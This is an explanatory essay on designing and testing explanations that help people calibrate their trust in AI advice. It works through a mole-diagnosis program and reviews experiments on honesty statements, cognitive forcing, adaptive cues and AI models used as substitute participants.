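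Participants' comments suggest how a warning about bias can raise trust. One participant reasoned that if the assistant said the data was biased, this was probably true, and that the assistant was more trustworthy than their own common sense. Another, as a designer would hope, went with their own answer when the assistant was unsure about the vegetables in a salad, and was right.

It is also unclear which part of the fairness explanation helped. It included a statement about fairness, but also specific information about why the assistant might be wrong about that dish. The honesty explanation gave a vaguer reason, a lack of similar training data, and the transparency explanation added a picture that some participants found hard to follow. The researchers kept the three explanations at similar lengths, but acknowledge that the baseline was shorter and that the fairness version may have been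 more technical. If the detail about the labellers made the difference, the statement about fairness may have been unnecessary.

The results for reported trust were different. Only the honesty explanations significantly raised the trust meter, although they had almost no effect on appropriate trust. In the researchers' model, the increase was 7.84 points in rounds where the assistant was wrong, but only about 3.2 points (7.84 − 4.63) where it was right. The honesty explanations therefore made trust respond less to whether the assistant was right.

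Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as trust that builds up and recovers better. Some of that trust may be reasonable, because an error is less surprising after an assistant has admitted that it is unsure. But one participant said they trusted the assistant because it mostly talked about being honest. The researchers had scripted those statements, and the assistant that made them was no more accurate than the others. A maker could add the same statements just as easily to a much worse system. The claim that no chef had labelled the photographs is more useful, because an auditor could check it.

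## Designing and testing an explanation for appropriate trust

The honesty explanations raised trust without good reason. To avoid this, a designer has to find out where users' trust differs from the system's capability before deciding what to tell them. Lee and See's recommendations and later research suggest a series of decisions, which a designer could work through for the mole program and its blurred photographs.

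### Finding the mismatch

The designer needs three figures for each kind of photograph: how often the program is right, how often doctors expect it to be right, and how often doctors are right without it. On clear photographs these might be 90, 84 and 75 per cent, and on blurred ones 60, 84 and 75 per cent. The doctors slightly undertrust the program on clear photographs, but they follow it anyway, so correcting this would not change their decisions. On blurred photographs they overtrust it and would be right more often without it.

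An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. Lee and See recommend showing operators how past performance depends on the situation and helping them recognise which situation they are in. To do this, the maker must sort the program's errors by sharpness, lighting, skin colour and anything else that might matter, and test enough photographs of each kind. If it tested only 50 blurred photographs and the program got 30 right, the true accuracy on blurred photographs could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent.

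The designer should also check that overtrust is the cause. Doctors may know that the program does badly on blurred photographs and still follow it because the clinic is running late. If they estimate its accuracy on these photographs correctly but follow it anyway, an explanation won't help, and they need more time or a different procedure.

### Choosing the information

Lee and See advise designers to give information about all three bases of trust by showing the system's past performance, revealing intermediate results that operators can understand, and relating the system's purpose to the user's goals. Doctors who use the mole program already know its purpose and overall accuracy, but not how well it performs on blurred photographs.

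Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish methods that inform people about a system's performance from those that explain its process. Users have to work out what the process implies for performance, and some are better at this than others. A doctor who reads that the program analyses fine texture may not realise that blur makes it less accurate, so the accuracy figure should come first.

A short reason is still worth adding because it helps her judge cases the figure doesn't cover, such as a photograph with glare across the mole. It may also keep her from giving up on the program. In studies Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

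The message should also name the function that blur affects. If the program still measures moles accurately in blurred photographs, a general warning could make doctors distrust the measurements too. Operators of the simulated plants did distinguish between functions in this way. But Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system lowered trust in similar, independent systems, so designers can't count on users to make the distinction unaided.

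Finally, the accuracy figure has to stay correct. Wischnewski and colleagues also sort methods by whether the trust they produce is warranted. An accuracy figure produces warranted trust only as long as the maker measures it again for each new version.

### Wording and layout

*Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) draws on cognitive psychology to identify four components of an explanation: perception (how people take in its form), semantics (what its words mean to them), intent (what it is for), and the user and context.

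Intent should influence the other choices. Verhagen and colleagues argue that an intent such as "to inform" or "to convince" is too vague, and that designers should state the purpose, the person and the situation together. Here the intent is to help a doctor, with a patient in the room, decide whether to set aside the program's diagnosis. Verhagen and colleagues also list convincing people as a possible intent, but it fits poorly with appropriate trust.

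A patient who photographs a mole at home would need a different message. She has no medical training to fall back on, so telling her to use her own judgement would be bad advice. She should take a sharper photograph or see a doctor.

On semantics, a doctor who reads "low confidence" may not know what is uncertain or why, but she can check a statement such as "this photograph is blurred". Lee and See cite research in which people assessed risks differently when they saw counts and specific cases instead of percentages. The designer should therefore test both "right about 12 times in 20" and "60 per cent accurate", because they may affect a doctor differently.

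For perception, Verhagen and colleagues apply the Gestalt principles, which describe how people see visual patterns. People first notice whatever stands out, and they group items that are close together or inside the same border, so the warning should share a box with the diagnosis.

Too much emphasis can also mislead. In research that Lee and See review, more urgent warnings increased compliance even when false alarms were common, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A flashing red sign might lead doctors to ignore a program that is still right on most blurred photographs. Lee and See add that the amount of information must suit the time available. *Explainable recommendation* notes that this is difficult because more complex decisions take more information to explain, and users then need more effort to use that information.

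Verhagen and colleagues illustrate their four components with a program that estimates the calories in a meal. It lists its confidence in each ingredient, gives its reasoning in words, and uses a picture to mark the match as best, good or unsure. They propose this design but do not test it. When Mehrotra and colleagues later included a similar picture in their transparency explanations, appropriate trust was no higher than with the plain baseline. The components can help designers spot what could go wrong with an explanation, but attending to them does not guarantee that it will work.

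### When to show it

Wischnewski and colleagues also sort methods by when people receive the information. The table lists examples from their survey and a possible use of each for the mole program.

| Time | Methods in the survey | Possible use for the mole program |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Training, information about capabilities and limits | Practice on clear and blurred photographs with known diagnoses |
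| During use | Warnings, confidence updates, explanations | A message on each blurred photograph |
| After use | Feedback on the person's or the system's performance | A monthly list of errors, sorted by sharpness |

Information given before use can help. When Khastgir and colleagues told people about the capabilities and limits of automated vehicles, trust rose in both more and less capable vehicles, but people also had fewer accidents with the less capable ones. Feedback after use had mixed results. Updates during use can help, as they did for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, but showing uncertainty increased people's workload in some studies.

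Photograph sharpness varies between patients, so the mole program should show its message with each blurred photograph. If it also showed the message with clear ones, four out of five messages would be irrelevant, and doctors would have good reason to stop reading them.

### The message and its predicted effect

These choices lead to a message such as this:

> This photograph is blurred, which hides fine detail that the program needs. On blurred photographs, the program's diagnosis is right about 12 times in 20. Doctors working alone are right about 15 times in 20. Take a sharper photograph if you can. If not, examine the mole yourself before you open the program's diagnosis.

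The message includes the doctors' own accuracy because a doctor can't tell from the program's figure alone whether to follow it. The message should make her follow the program less often on blurred photographs and just as often on clear ones. If she had been following it on every photograph, setting it aside on half the blurred ones would raise her accuracy from 84 to 85.5 per cent, but setting it aside on half of all photographs would lower it to 79.5 per cent.

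A designer who writes down this prediction in advance can learn something from each way it might fail.

| Following on blurred photographs | Following on clear photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The message works as intended |
| Falls | Falls | Doctors have become more sceptical in general |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Doctors miss the message, doubt it or cannot act on it |
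| Rises | Rises | Doctors take the message as a sign of a good program |

### What co-design workshops add

This message deals only with whether the diagnosis is right, but people may have other reasons to trust or distrust a system. For *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) ran three workshops with 13 graduate students who were designing or developing AI. The students imagined a system to help family doctors and patients manage diabetes. They listed the people it would affect and sketched how they would design it with those people.

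Much of the discussion was about data and control. Participants wanted the system to collect only the data it needed and to let patients see where their data went. One group suggested reminding a patient who missed an insulin dose and alerting the doctor only if the patient did not respond. Others wanted a slider to set how much information is shown, and a way to report wrong analyses.

For the mole program, these ideas suggest a patient might trust the diagnosis but not the way the clinic stores her photograph. The maker could also use a button for reporting errors to learn which other kinds of photograph cause trouble. One participant said that being able to give feedback would make them trust the system more to do right next time. That trust would be justified only if the maker acted on the reports.

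No one took part as a patient or practising family doctor, and the students did not test their ideas. Workshops like these can show designers what an explanation might need to cover, but not whether it makes trust more appropriate.

### Making people think before they see advice

The message prompts the doctor to examine the mole before she opens the diagnosis. This prompt is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

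Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general rule about when to follow the AI and rarely evaluate each explanation. To test whether prompts could change this, the researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from about ten options.

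A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In two ordinary designs, people saw this at once, and one of these designs also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs were meant to make people think:

- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first and could then revise it.
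- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

There was also a condition without AI. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary designs, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. Lower trust may be an improvement if people trusted the AI too much before, but doctors may stop using a program they dislike. A 30-second wait would also add 50 minutes to a doctor's work over 100 photographs. Applying the wait only to the 20 blurred photographs, on which her own judgement is better than the program's, would reduce this to 10 minutes.

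The prompts helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a lasting motivation to make mental effort. Wischnewski and colleagues report that Kraus and colleagues found such people also made more use of information about a system's reliability. Prompts and disclosures about reliability may therefore help least when people are not inclined to check.

Less overreliance also does not prove that people got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and later evidence does not settle whether they did. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, but the only study their tally cites for this is Buçinca and colleagues' own.

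In many experiments, participants give their own answer before they see the advice. If answering first reduces overreliance, these experiments may underestimate how much people overrely on products that show the advice immediately.

### Cues for people who overtrust

Another option is to interrupt only the people who seem to need it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either let the drone inspect the road automatically or examined the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90 per cent reliable in good weather and 50 per cent in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 per cent of the time on average.

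Okamura and Yamada define overtrust much as Mehrotra and colleagues' rules do, by comparing who the person thinks is better with who actually is. The program cannot observe what she thinks, so when she chooses automatic inspection, it infers that she thinks the drone is better. It gives a cue if she chooses automatic inspection while the drone is worse and has also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

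The cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." All participants could see the drone's current reliability on the screen throughout, but those who received no cue did not change their behaviour when they overtrusted the drone. The cues significantly changed people's choices, and one of the four cue groups also had a significantly higher d′ than the group without cues.

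The experiment suggests why displaying a correct figure may not be enough. Someone who is used to using the automation may no longer look at the figure, and she gets little evidence that she could do better by hand. A cue can break this habit, but participants may have just obeyed it. Lee and See warn that people may comply with a command when they would not act on information alone, so the change in participants' choices does not establish that their trust changed.

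The method also depends on knowing whether the person or the system is more accurate. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, but a clinic would have to estimate the program's accuracy on each photograph and each doctor's accuracy. If these estimates were good enough, the program could withhold its diagnosis on blurred photographs, which would give the average doctor the full gain, to 87 per cent, without any message. A cue is the better choice when the estimates are uncertain, because a doctor who is poor at judging blurred photographs can still use the program's answer.

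Later systems try to predict the effect of a cue. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that decides when to show confidence information by comparing how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a robot that inferred people's trust from their interactions and adapted its behaviour, which improved the team's performance. This improvement does not necessarily mean that people's trust became more accurate, since the robot was adjusting to them.

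### A sound test

To find out whether the message about blur works, the maker needs to compare four conditions: doctors alone, the program alone, doctors who see the program's diagnosis, and doctors who also see the message. The first two are baselines for judging whether working together helps at all, and comparing the last two shows what the message adds. A fifth group could see an irrelevant message of the same length, in case any extra text makes doctors slow down or trust the program more.

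The test must also contain enough wrong advice. In a typical set of 50 photographs, 40 clear and 10 blurred, the program would make about eight errors. A doctor working alone would be right on about six of these, if her errors were unrelated to the program's. Six cases per doctor are too few to judge well whether she can keep a right answer when the program disagrees. With 25 photographs of each kind, there would be about nine such cases. But the program would then be right on only 75 per cent of the photographs, and doctors might learn to trust it less than they would in the clinic. The researchers should report results for clear and blurred photographs separately, and weight them to match the mixture in a clinic.

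Some blurred photographs should appear without the message, because the program will sometimes fail to detect blur. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. Doctors who get used to the message may assume that a photograph without it is good enough.

Participants also need something to lose, so researchers often pay them for correct answers. For the mole program, researchers could use old photographs with known laboratory results and deduct more money for a missed cancer than for a needless removal. This would put no patient at risk, though the stakes would still be lower than in a real diagnosis.

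The doctors should use the program for weeks and receive laboratory results as they would in practice. Each group's cases should come in random order. Lee and See report that people who start with an unreliable system continue to trust and use it less after it improves. If one group happened to get most of its blurred photographs on the first day, the resulting difference in trust or use could be mistaken for an effect of the message.

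The researchers then need to record how often doctors follow right and wrong advice on each kind of photograph, and ask them how accurate they think the program is on each. Asking doctors whether their trust is appropriate is no substitute for these measurements. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that calibration has to be judged against a system's performance, but the study did not measure performance and relied on users' own view of whether their trust matched it. A doctor who trusted the mole program at 84 per cent on every photograph might sincerely say that her trust matched its performance, even if the program was less accurate on some kinds of photograph.

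### Who took part, and what helped

Few published experiments meet these conditions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, such as members of the public or online crowd workers. The studies averaged about 309 participants, so sample size is less of a problem than how much the participants differ from the intended users. Half the studies acknowledged that their participants were laypeople or that the tasks did not match their expertise and stakes. Wischnewski and colleagues found similar gaps in the 96 papers they reviewed. None was a field study, only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts, and only two papers concerned medicine.

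Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, which lets researchers control exactly when it is wrong. But real errors often follow a pattern, such as being more common on blurred photographs. If a simulated AI makes errors at random, participants have no pattern to learn, and the experiment may underestimate how well people calibrate their trust.

Raees and Papangelis also classify common interventions and conditions by their effect on appropriate reliance.

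| Effect | Intervention or condition |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, deductive explanations, a second opinion, measures that change the effort of checking |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example, explanations by feature, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The helpful entries mostly give people a reason or a way to examine the advice, which fits the argument that explanations work when checking is worthwhile. But each entry in the table rests on only one to three papers, and the entry for examples does not cite Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which examples did improve people's decisions. Designers also usually cannot choose how difficult a task is. The table is more useful for choosing what to test next than for ruling anything out.

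### AI models as substitute participants

Experts are expensive to recruit, so some researchers have asked whether AI models could take their place. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five published human studies. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations by their effects, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

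Kenny and colleagues compare ranks because a model's scores can be wrong while their order is right. An inaccurate thermometer can still show which of two rooms is warmer if its errors are small compared with the difference in temperature. By the same reasoning, models are least dependable at ranking two explanations that have similar effects on people.

The average correlation across all five studies was 0.65. For reliance, the researchers used Chen and colleagues' income-prediction task, where the average was 0.67. People had done best with similar examples, second best without AI, and worst with highlighted features. All 14 models had positive correlations, but only four reproduced this order exactly.

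Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, and half of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.5. Nine models scored exactly 0.5 because they reversed two neighbouring conditions. A designer who relied on one of these models would have concluded either that examples do not help or that highlights do no harm, contrary to the human results.

On a second version of the task, which used short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their answers. A language model that understands a text easily may therefore be a poor stand-in for a person who finds it difficult.

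The reliance comparison also used final accuracy, which can rise just because people follow more advice. To predict whether the message about blur makes trust more appropriate, a model would have to reproduce how doctors respond to right diagnoses and, separately, to wrong ones. It would also need to reproduce the effects of fatigue, a waiting patient and weeks of use, none of which these tests covered. Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated answers from one model do not represent the differences between people.

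They recommend comparing explanations that differ substantially, trying several models and wordings, and then still testing the most promising explanations on people. The mole program's maker could use models in this way to discard a confusing draft of its message before involving doctors. It would still need doctors to find out whether they disregard the program's advice on blurred photographs and continue to follow it on clear ones.
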